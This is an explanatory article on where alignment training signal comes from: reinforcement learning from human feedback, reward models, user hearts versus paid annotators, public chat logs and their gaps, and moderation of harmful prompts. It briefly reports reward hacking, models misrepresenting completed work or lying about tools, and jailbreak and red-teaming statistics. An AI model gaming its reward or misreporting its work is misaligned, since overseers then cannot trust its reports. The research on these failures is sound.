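# Real user conversations and paid annotation as sources of training signal for AI alignment

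## What are the three sources, and how does a human judgement train a model?

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage the model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not do what a person asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and describes the further training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

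AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In practice, this involves training that depends on human judgement, because somebody has to show the model a good answer or mark one answer as better than another. Developers get these judgements from users of a deployed system, annotators they hire, and domain experts such as physicians.

### Who supplies the judgements

A user of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold on an answer and attach a heart to it. Users are not paid to do this or told when to do it, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found hearts on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. This is explicit feedback because the user rates the answer deliberately. Han and colleagues call it implicit, but that word fits better when a developer infers the judgement from what the user says or does next, such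 as correcting the answer.

Paid annotators work under instructions that shape what counts as a better answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. A contractor read a prompt, rated several answers from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, and ranked the answers from best to worst. Researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

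Domain experts can write the criteria used to score a model's answers, as physicians did for HealthBench, a 2025 test of how models handle conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its rubrics, the lists of criteria for scoring each answer. The rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, covering areas such as clinical accuracy, completeness and communication. In this literature, "expert" doesn't always mean a domain expert. Han and colleagues use "expert annotators" for people trained to apply a company's guidelines, who need no professional background.

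### Prompt, answer and judgement

An item in an alignment dataset consists of a prompt, an answer, and a judgement of that answer. Each can come from a different source, so the term "user data" is ambiguous. Users may have written the prompts while contractors judged the answers, or users may have done both. In the first case, users determine which subjects the model is trained on, but not which answers are judged better.

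InstructGPT is a mixture of this kind. Its prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. OpenAI had notified them that it might train on these prompts. Contractors supplied the judgements. They had only the prompt to help them guess what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

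In HealthBench, a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, the model under test writes the answers, and another model scores them using a rubric written by physicians. No physician reads the answers being scored.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompt | Who or what wrote the answer | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations | Mostly contractors | Contractors | No separate judge: the model copies the answer |
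| InstructGPT comparisons | Mostly customers | Models | Contractors |
| Meta AI hearts | Users | Meta AI | Users |
| HealthBench | Mostly a language model | The model under test | A judge model, using physicians' criteria |

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

The simplest way to use human work is supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a good answer to a prompt, and training adjusts the model to make each token of that answer more probable. OpenAI did this first, with 11,295 training prompts from contractors and 1,430 from customers. Contractors had to write most of the prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. They made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with worked examples, and wrote prompts to fit the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list. The contractors' prompts were less varied than their number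 suggests, because the researchers made several training prompts from a single instruction by swapping the worked examples.

A demonstration shows the model one good answer but not how much worse another would have been, so comparisons supply that information. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Customers wrote 26,584 of the training prompts for this stage, about 80%.

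The pairs train a reward model: a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score of an answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

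When the scores are equal, the gap d is 0 and the probability that A wins is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the annotators' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the larger penalty shifts the scores further. The penalty cannot fall to zero across a dataset because annotators contradict one another. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time.

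The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. Anything in the score that depends only on the prompt, such as an annotator's boredom with the subject, also cancels out because it affects both answers equally.

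### Learning from a single thumbs-up

A user who clicks a thumbs-up has usually seen one answer, so there is no pair. The standard treatment is to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The reward model gives the answer a score s, the formula becomes

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

and the penalty is −log P if the user clicked and −log(1 − P) if not. A score of 1 again means 73%, but this is now the chance that one answer, taken alone, earns a click.

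Han and colleagues trained such a model on a million Meta AI answers, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one, so they raised the share of hearted answers in the training data to 10%. This inflates the predicted probabilities. If the examples are otherwise a fair sample, answers with a predicted 50% chance of a heart would receive one about 0.9% of the time in live use. The inflation doesn't change the order of the scores, which is what matters when comparing answers.

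Two other differences from paired data are harder to remove. A missing heart can mean that the user disliked the answer, or that the user liked it and moved on, and the dataset records both as "no". The effect of the prompt also no longer cancels out. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often give them as a goodbye. The model therefore learns partly to predict the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. A thumbs-down button helps with the first problem, since a "no" is then an actual complaint.

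### From scores to behaviour

The reward model only scores answers. To change how the chatbot behaves, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For InstructGPT, the model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model towards higher scores. All 31,144 training prompts at this stage came from customers. No person judged the answers, but through the reward model, the contractors' earlier choices influenced how InstructGPT responded to requests they might never have seen.

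The reward model is an imperfect copy of its judges, and a chatbot trained hard against it can find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. OpenAI's safeguard was a charge for drifting from the fine-tuned model:

adjusted reward = score − β × log(p(new) / p(old)),

where p(new) and p(old) are the probabilities of the answer under the model in training and under the fine-tuned one, and β sets the strength of the charge. An answer that has become twice as probable loses 0.69β.

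A developer can also combine judgements from annotators and users. Meta's experiments gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward from annotators' pairs, 0.3 to a safety reward from annotators, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to a reward from users' hearts. Each reward had its own prompts. The hearts model scored answers to live requests, while the helpfulness model scored answers to a mixture of live requests and annotators' prompts. Unlike in OpenAI's method, the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, and training used the one that scored best.

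On prompts from customers absent from the training data, contractors preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. However, contractors rather than customers judged the answers, and contractors' judgements had also been used to train the model, so the 85% figure measures success by the same standard used in training.

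Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared these versions with their model trained on demonstrations alone. Contractors preferred the FLAN and T0 versions less than 30% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because the public collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Yet contractors had also written most of the prompts used to train the model they preferred. It seems that paid writers can produce prompts fairly close to real use when they know what users want to do.

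### Where the word "organic" comes from

Organic data are conversations and ratings from unpaid people who use a system for their own purposes. *Beyond Turing* (2019), a paper on evaluating dialogue systems, contrasted paid users with "real" ones before today's chatbots existed. In its borderline example, a crowdworker who tests a system for money, finds it useful and comes back becomes a real user on the second visit, because the distinction depends on why the person is using the system.

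De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) argued in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that much language research lacked ecological validity because its data came from people who had no need for the system. Ecological validity is the degree to which findings hold in naturally occurring situations. For example, one dataset of questions about images was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a "smart robot". When blind people asked about photos they had taken of their own surroundings, they wanted text read to them in 21% of cases, and models built for the crowdworkers' questions struggled with blind people's questions.

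*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) compared training data from players of a fantasy role-playing game with data from paid crowdworkers. People played characters in conversation with a chatbot, and the researchers trained new versions on what the players said. The models were tested on picking the true next line of a player's conversation out of 20 candidates. With equal amounts of training data, players' lines gave 83.59% accuracy and crowdworkers' lines 80.63%. Each player's line cost a fifth as much as a crowdworker's, and the only expense was advertising. Over three rounds of training, in which the researchers added players' data to the crowdworkers', accuracy rose from 81.61% to 87.63% on players' conversations but only from 87.12% to 87.72% on a test set from crowdworkers. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the model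 on the kind of conversation it would be used for, and not simply from players providing better training data.

A paper with "deployment" in its title may use conversations with paid workers rather than real users. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) improved a chatbot's accuracy by up to 9.4 points using its own later conversations, but those conversations were with crowdworkers.

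The term "organic users" appears in the work of a group at Meta that put a chatbot on a public website. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) reasoned that researchers' instructions to annotators largely determine what a dataset contains, and that the resulting data are unlikely to follow the public's changing wishes. A deployed system is exposed to those wishes directly. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then trained the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

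The game's method does not work for assistants. In the game both sides play characters, so the chatbot can copy the player's lines. An assistant that copied a person asking for a recipe would learn to ask for recipes, so the developer has to learn from the person's reaction to the answer instead. This makes the ratings more important, but both Meta teams warned that organic users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some will try to mislead the system.

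## How do real users' requests differ from those written for pay?

A person paid to write prompts has to think of something to ask, while a user already wants something. To measure how much this changes the requests, researchers need a deployment log, the stored record of conversations between users and a released system. AI companies rarely publish theirs, because the conversations are private and rivals could learn from them. Outside researchers have therefore relied heavily on two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each hold about a million conversations.

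### Two public logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by giving people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. They put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations, where people could use them without an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

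The offer influenced who took it up. About a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. People also shared the link on Reddit, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the hosting site attracted many users from the IT community.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) draws its conversations from a free website where people tried out and compared language models. Between April and August 2023, visitors could chat with one model, with two models of their choice side by side, or with two anonymous models in a contest called Chatbot Arena. The site offered 25 models, but almost half of the conversations were with its default, an open model called Vicuna-13B. The team kept people interested by publishing rankings of the models.

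People testing a chatbot and people who need a letter written are both organic users, but they have different purposes. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions.

The two logs also differ in content. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed both with *Clio*, an Anthropic tool that uses a language model to summarise each conversation and then groups similar summaries. In a large share of WildChat conversations, the user wanted a prompt for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to find the limits of what a model could or would do, some of them hostile. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing the two logs, also found the Midjourney requests in WildChat, and a cluster of chemistry conversations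 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Some of these patterns may come from very few people. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into 20 topics and found that two of them contained many near-copies of the same template, which somebody may have submitted with a script. A log of a million conversations can therefore contain far fewer than a million independent requests.

### Length, turns, languages and vagueness

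Three other collections show what people write when the aim is to build a dataset. Anthropic HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, came from paid crowdworkers. Staff at the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, and volunteers wrote Open Assistant, so neither is a pure case of writing for pay. The figures below for Anthropic HH are from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest are from Zhao and colleagues. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

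| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Average tokens per prompt | Average turns | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Paid crowdworkers | 18.9 | 2.3 | All |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 33.4 | 2.3 | 56% |
| Dolly | Company staff | 110.3 | 1.0 | All |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models | 69.8 | 2.0 | 78% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 295.6 | 2.5 | 53% |

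WildChat's prompts average about 300 tokens, almost 16 times as long as Anthropic HH's. The standard deviation is about 1,600 tokens, so a small number of very long prompts must be pulling the average up, and a typical prompt may be much shorter. For example, nine prompts of 30 tokens and one of 2,700 average 297.

Pasted material probably explains many of the longest user requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text that the user had supplied. An annotator who wanted to ask for help with an email would have to invent the email first. Still, Dolly's prompts are longer on average than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so length alone does not distinguish users' prompts from those written for a dataset.

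The number of turns distinguishes real users' requests from paid ones even less. Anthropic's crowdworkers averaged more turns than visitors to the LMSYS site because they were paid to hold conversations. Dolly's format, however, allowed only one question and one answer. In WildChat, 59% of conversations ended after one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten.

Open Assistant is nearly as multilingual as WildChat, but its mix of languages is different. Spanish makes up 17.6% of turns in Open Assistant and 2.7% in WildChat, while Chinese makes up 4.1% in Open Assistant and 13.4% in WildChat. Recruiting contributors can evidently produce data in many languages, but not necessarily in the proportions a particular chatbot will encounter.

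A larger difference is the number of people involved. Anthropic HH has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or roughly 2,400 each. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have about five conversations per IP address. An address is not exactly a person, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A group of 143 people cannot draw on as many jobs, hobbies and problems as 200,000 people can.

Real users also write vague requests, change topics abruptly and mix languages. One WildChat user typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which could be a request for advice on price, paperwork or repairs. Another asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then in the next message asked for code for a web page that splits a bill. A third asked in Chinese how to write a paper's introduction but used the English word "introduction". Zhao and colleagues concluded that a chatbot often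 needs more than one exchange to satisfy a natural prompt. They based this on reading examples and did not count vague prompts or compare them with annotators' prompts, so the size of the difference remains unknown.

Many real requests are also too easy to be informative. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score users' prompts by how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. In users' votes between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, GPT-4 won 52% of the time on 50 high-scoring prompts but only 22% on 50 low-scoring ones. If a strong and a weak model answer a request about equally well, a reward model learns little from comparing their answers. Developers who train on users' prompts therefore have reason to filter them, although filtering also makes the data less representative of what users ask.

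Zhao and colleagues tested whether WildChat includes the kinds of requests found in the written collections. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on the opening prompts of each collection and measured how well each resulting model predicted the prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant's prompts better than any except the one trained on Open Assistant, and came close to the best score on Dolly. WildChat's larger size may have helped, but the researchers also compared 10,000 prompts from each collection on a two-dimensional map that groups prompts by meaning. WildChat overlapped almost completely with the other collections and extended into areas they lacked. Such a map can hide differences, but people writing for a dataset seem to produce mostly requests that users also make, and to miss others.

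### What people ask commercial chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic can study users who are far more typical than those in either public log. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model assigned each message to a topic, and no researcher read any of them. The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear on its own.

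By mid-2025, practical guidance such as tutoring and how-to advice made up about 29% of messages. Writing and looking up information each made up about 24%, programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. The share of messages unrelated to paid work had grown from 53% to 73% in a year, mainly because existing users changed their habits.

Claude's users differed from ChatGPT's. Tamkin and colleagues studied a million conversations on Claude.ai and found that building web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10%. Chatterji and colleagues cite a later analysis in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute part of the gap with ChatGPT to differences between the two companies' users, and part to Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve a job task.

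WildChat does not closely resemble either service. Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of 1,000 sampled conversations as "assisting or creative writing" and 6.7% as coding. But Tamkin and colleagues, using their own categories, found that coding made up 15–25% of conversations in both public logs. The measured share of coding in the same log can therefore be two or three times as high depending on who classifies it, so small differences between studies mean little.

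Even figures from one company can be hard to combine. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public data page, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Using this data, Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) notes that work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Chatterji and colleagues had put work at 27% in June 2025, so joining the two series would suggest a recovery that may never have happened. Southern (2026) similarly points out in *ChatGPT Data* that requests for information rose less in the new data than in the earlier figures. Writing's share fell in both series.

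Real users' requests also vary with the time of day, week and year. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. Annotators asked for varied prompts would be unlikely to reproduce this pattern, and a log from a single week would miss most of it.

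The most important change is in the form of the request. In Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a file system. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. In Claude Code, the model made many of the choices that a person would have made in a chat, and neither public log from 2023–24 contains much evidence of how well models do this.

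### How a change of topics changes the failure rate

Distribution shift is a difference between the requests a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Testing has the same problem when the test requests differ from current ones. In this invented example, a model fails at a fixed rate on each type of request, and only the mix of types changes.

| Type of request | Failure rate | Share in an old log | Share in current use |
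|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Advice | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| Multi-step tasks with tools | 10% | 5% | 30% |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its failure rate:

old log: (0.80 × 1%) + (0.15 × 2%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 1.6%

current use: (0.40 × 1%) + (0.30 × 2%) + (0.30 × 10%) = 4.0%

The model fails two and a half times as often, even though it has not become worse at anything. A developer who tested it on the old log would underestimate how often it fails after release.

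A developer who knows the current shares can correct the overall failure rate simply by weighting the failure rates from the old log by the new shares. This doesn't work when the old log contains no examples of a type, because it then provides no failure rate for that type. It also doesn't work when requests with the same label become harder. If tasks with tools grow longer and the model now fails on 20% of them, the overall rate is 7.0%, but reweighting the old figures would still give 4.0%.

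The mix of requests in the training data determines which tasks the model practises and which tasks the reward model has judgements to learn from. A reward model trained on few preference pairs about tool use has to extrapolate from pairs about writing and advice. This problem arises with annotators' prompts as much as with old logs. In the fantasy-game experiment, for instance, players' data helped far more on players' conversations than on crowdworkers'.

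### Do old public chats predict current failures?

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which tested how well WildChat conversations predict rates of undesirable behaviour in ChatGPT. Five recent OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote a new final answer to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A language model then checked the answers for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and sexual content. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with estimates based on roughly 200,000 or more private ChatGPT conversations per model.

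Predictions for three of the models, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, were off by a factor of about three on average. If a behaviour occurred once in 10,000 conversations, a typical prediction might be once in 3,300 or once in 30,000. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Predictions from WildChat had errors only 1.86 times as large as those from OpenAI's own earlier usage data.

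An error of a factor of three is too large for checking whether an update has halved the rate of a failure. But the most common behaviours were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so WildChat prompts could usually still be used to distinguish common behaviours from rare ones. They also revealed some faults specific to one model. GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to use its search tool as a calculator, and it did so about as often on WildChat prompts as in live use.

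The size of the sample limits what such a test can detect. If a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain three cases on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − exp(−3), or 95%. The test could easily miss rarer behaviours.

Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model had completed. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for much of this difference. WildChat would probably be an even worse guide to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the comparison used ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are far less common.

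These results make sense because the models wrote new final answers, so the quality of GPT-3.5's last reply in 2023 did not matter. The test reused only the user's request and any earlier turns. People still ask chatbots to explain things and draft emails, and such a request from 2023 can still expose a fault in a 2026 model. However, a 2023 chat cannot show what a model does after two hours of editing files. Zheng and colleagues suggested a similar approach to training in 2023, keeping users' prompts and generating new answers with better models. The OpenAI test measured failure rates, though, so it does not establish that a model trained on old prompts would behave well.

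Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with artificial test conversations. They ranked models from several companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found any fault in their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The agreement could mean that ordinary requests reveal a general tendency to behave safely or, as the researchers acknowledge, that common faults such as invented facts largely determine both scores. Either way, realistic requests seem less important for ranking models than for estimating how often something goes wrong.

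A newer log would help only if it recorded ordinary use. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end of the log, and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the apparently non-conversational activity.

### Who is missing from the logs

Every log leaves people out, and those people probably ask for different things. WildChat's users had to accept a data collection agreement, then confirm in a second window that their conversations might be published. Someone with a medical worry or a confidential contract had good reason to leave. Suppose that 10% of requests concern health, and that people with such requests are half as likely as others to accept. Health would make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%, of the published log, and no one could detect the shortfall from the log alone.

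WildChat's users consented to having their conversations logged, which may have left the log with too few requests about ordinary private matters. It may also have too many illicit requests, because WildChat asked for no name or account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people with requests they would avoid making elsewhere.

Efforts to protect privacy also remove some real requests. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of raw Claude.ai conversations contained details that could identify a person or a specific group. WildChat's researchers tried to mask such details and keep the conversation, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried to remove the whole conversation. Removing whole conversations would tend to exclude requests for help with CVs, personal letters and similar documents, which are among the things people most need help with.

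The companies' own studies have different gaps. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, users who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Leaving out banned accounts presumably makes misuse look rarer. Leaving out users who opted out is especially relevant to training, because their requests are also missing from the training data.

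How many people this affects depends on the default. A company that trains on conversations unless users object loses those who care enough to change a setting, while one that asks for permission first keeps only those who agree, probably a smaller and less typical group. In June 2025, Anthropic stated on its website that it did not train Claude on users' conversations by default. By April 2026, the same passage no longer included that statement. Changing the default can alter the mix of requests available for training even if people keep using the chatbot in the same way.

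The largest known gap in the data is company accounts. OpenAI's study covered only consumer plans, and the company says in *How India uses ChatGPT* that its figures probably understate business use as a result. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through its API, and organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data.

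These exclusions can produce misleading trends. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to code editors and agents that use the models through the API, which the study did not cover. If so, matching training prompts to the ChatGPT figures would give programming less weight even though people were using models for it more.

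Both public logs recorded only text, so they contain no images. In *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, OpenAI describes multimedia as ChatGPT's fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. The text-only limit may partly explain WildChat's many requests for Midjourney prompts, because its users could ask for a description to paste into an image generator but not for the picture.

Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying writers for prompts about confidential contracts or long office tasks, without reading any customer's files. For InstructGPT, OpenAI similarly had contractors write prompts to match the uses that applicants had described. Developers still need to find out what the missing customers ask for and how often.

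## How much hostile or deceptive material does each source contain?

Some users in a deployment log make harmful requests, such as asking for help with a fraud, or try to get around the model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Both add prompts to the data. Users may also rate answers dishonestly, for reasons other than quality, which can label a bad answer as good. Developers also pay people, known as red-teamers, to provoke failures.

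### Harmful requests

The simplest way to compare sources is to run one moderation classifier, a program that flags prohibited content, over all of them. Zhao and colleagues did this with OpenAI's classifier. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, later applied it to 142,808 publicly shared conversations with five commercial chatbots. The latest of these conversations dates from October 2025.

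| Collection | Who wrote the messages | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Anonymous users of a free chatbot | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | Users who published their conversations | 2.9% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 0.53% |
| Dolly | Company staff | 0.00% |

ShareChat's rate ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, a search product, to 4.0% on Grok, xAI's chatbot. These figures probably understate the rate in ordinary use, since people are unlikely to publish conversations that embarrass them.

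Most of this material is sexual. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the flagged user messages in WildChat and appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so we can't learn much from the overall rates about how often people want help with weapons or fraud. The rates also depend on the classifier. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. The share flagged by at least one classifier, 10.46%, may therefore be closer to the true rate.

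Rates also differ between models on the same website. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reports that users' messages triggered the harassment or hate flags in 0.54% of English LMSYS conversations with Claude 1, but in 7.21% of those with a small open model, FastChat-T5. Most of the variation between models was already present in users' first messages, so it seems to reflect who used each model, or what they wanted to try, more than how the model behaved.

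Companies' enforcement figures are hard to turn into a rate of misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but it also bans people for using Claude from unsupported regions, and it doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside the figure. Automated labelling can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one even in ordinary conversations, unless it can answer that there is none.

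With paid annotators, the developer largely decides how much harmful material to collect. Staff writing a dataset for their employer have little reason to ask for pornography. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests moderation filters with 1,250 prompts that trained annotators wrote about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, at severity levels from safe to high. If one in 1,000 real requests were harmful in these ways, a random sample of 1,250 would contain about one. Paid writing is therefore an efficient way to obtain rare examples, but it can't show how often they occur in real use.

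### Moderation classifiers and real prompts

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that 7.10% of 10,166 prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts. The prompts came from two weeks in spring 2023. A classifier first screened out those most likely to be safe, and four researchers labelled the rest.

They then tested existing classifiers on these prompts. They also trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on different datasets to see which training data worked best.

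| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on six other datasets | 37.2% | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% |

HateBERT caught most of the toxic prompts, but about 15 of every 16 prompts it flagged were harmless. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the classifiers' training data, much of which came from social media. People there usually state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, which can be polite even when they request toxic content. The choice of training data made the most difference for jailbreaks. RoBERTa caught 5.1% of them after training on the six other datasets and 83.5% after training on ToxicChat. However, ToxicChat's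 training and test prompts came from the same website and the same two weeks, so the RoBERTa model trained on it would probably do less well on prompts from elsewhere.

A classifier that misses this much also makes toxicity look rarer than it is. OpenAI's tool would have flagged only about 1% of these prompts (7.1% × 0.117 / 0.843). The tool flagged 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Zheng and colleagues expected the true figure to be higher.

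Classifiers in 2026 are much better, but they still miss many harmful requests. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models on a new test, setting each to flag at most 5% of safe requests. Their own classifier, Iris, caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best caught 66.1%. Lin and colleagues used a different test, so these figures don't directly measure progress since 2023.

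Older tests have also become too easy. Many of the models scored above 95% on several public benchmarks, as measured by a score that combines the two columns in the table above. OpenAI's recent models also passed its standard test of whether models handle disallowed requests properly almost perfectly, so for GPT-5 it reported results on a harder set of conversations representative of actual use.

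### Paid attacks and spontaneous ones

Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make its models behave badly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks that resulted. After each message, the worker chose the more harmful of two answers. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations.

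About 50 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Paying by the task rewarded speed, and some workers reused a single sentence, changing only a word or two. In a sample that other workers reviewed, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech and violence. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. In informal tests, Anthropic's researchers found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

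The crowdworkers also had trouble judging whether their attacks had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether workers who asked for bomb-making instructions knew enough to tell if the answer was dangerous. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

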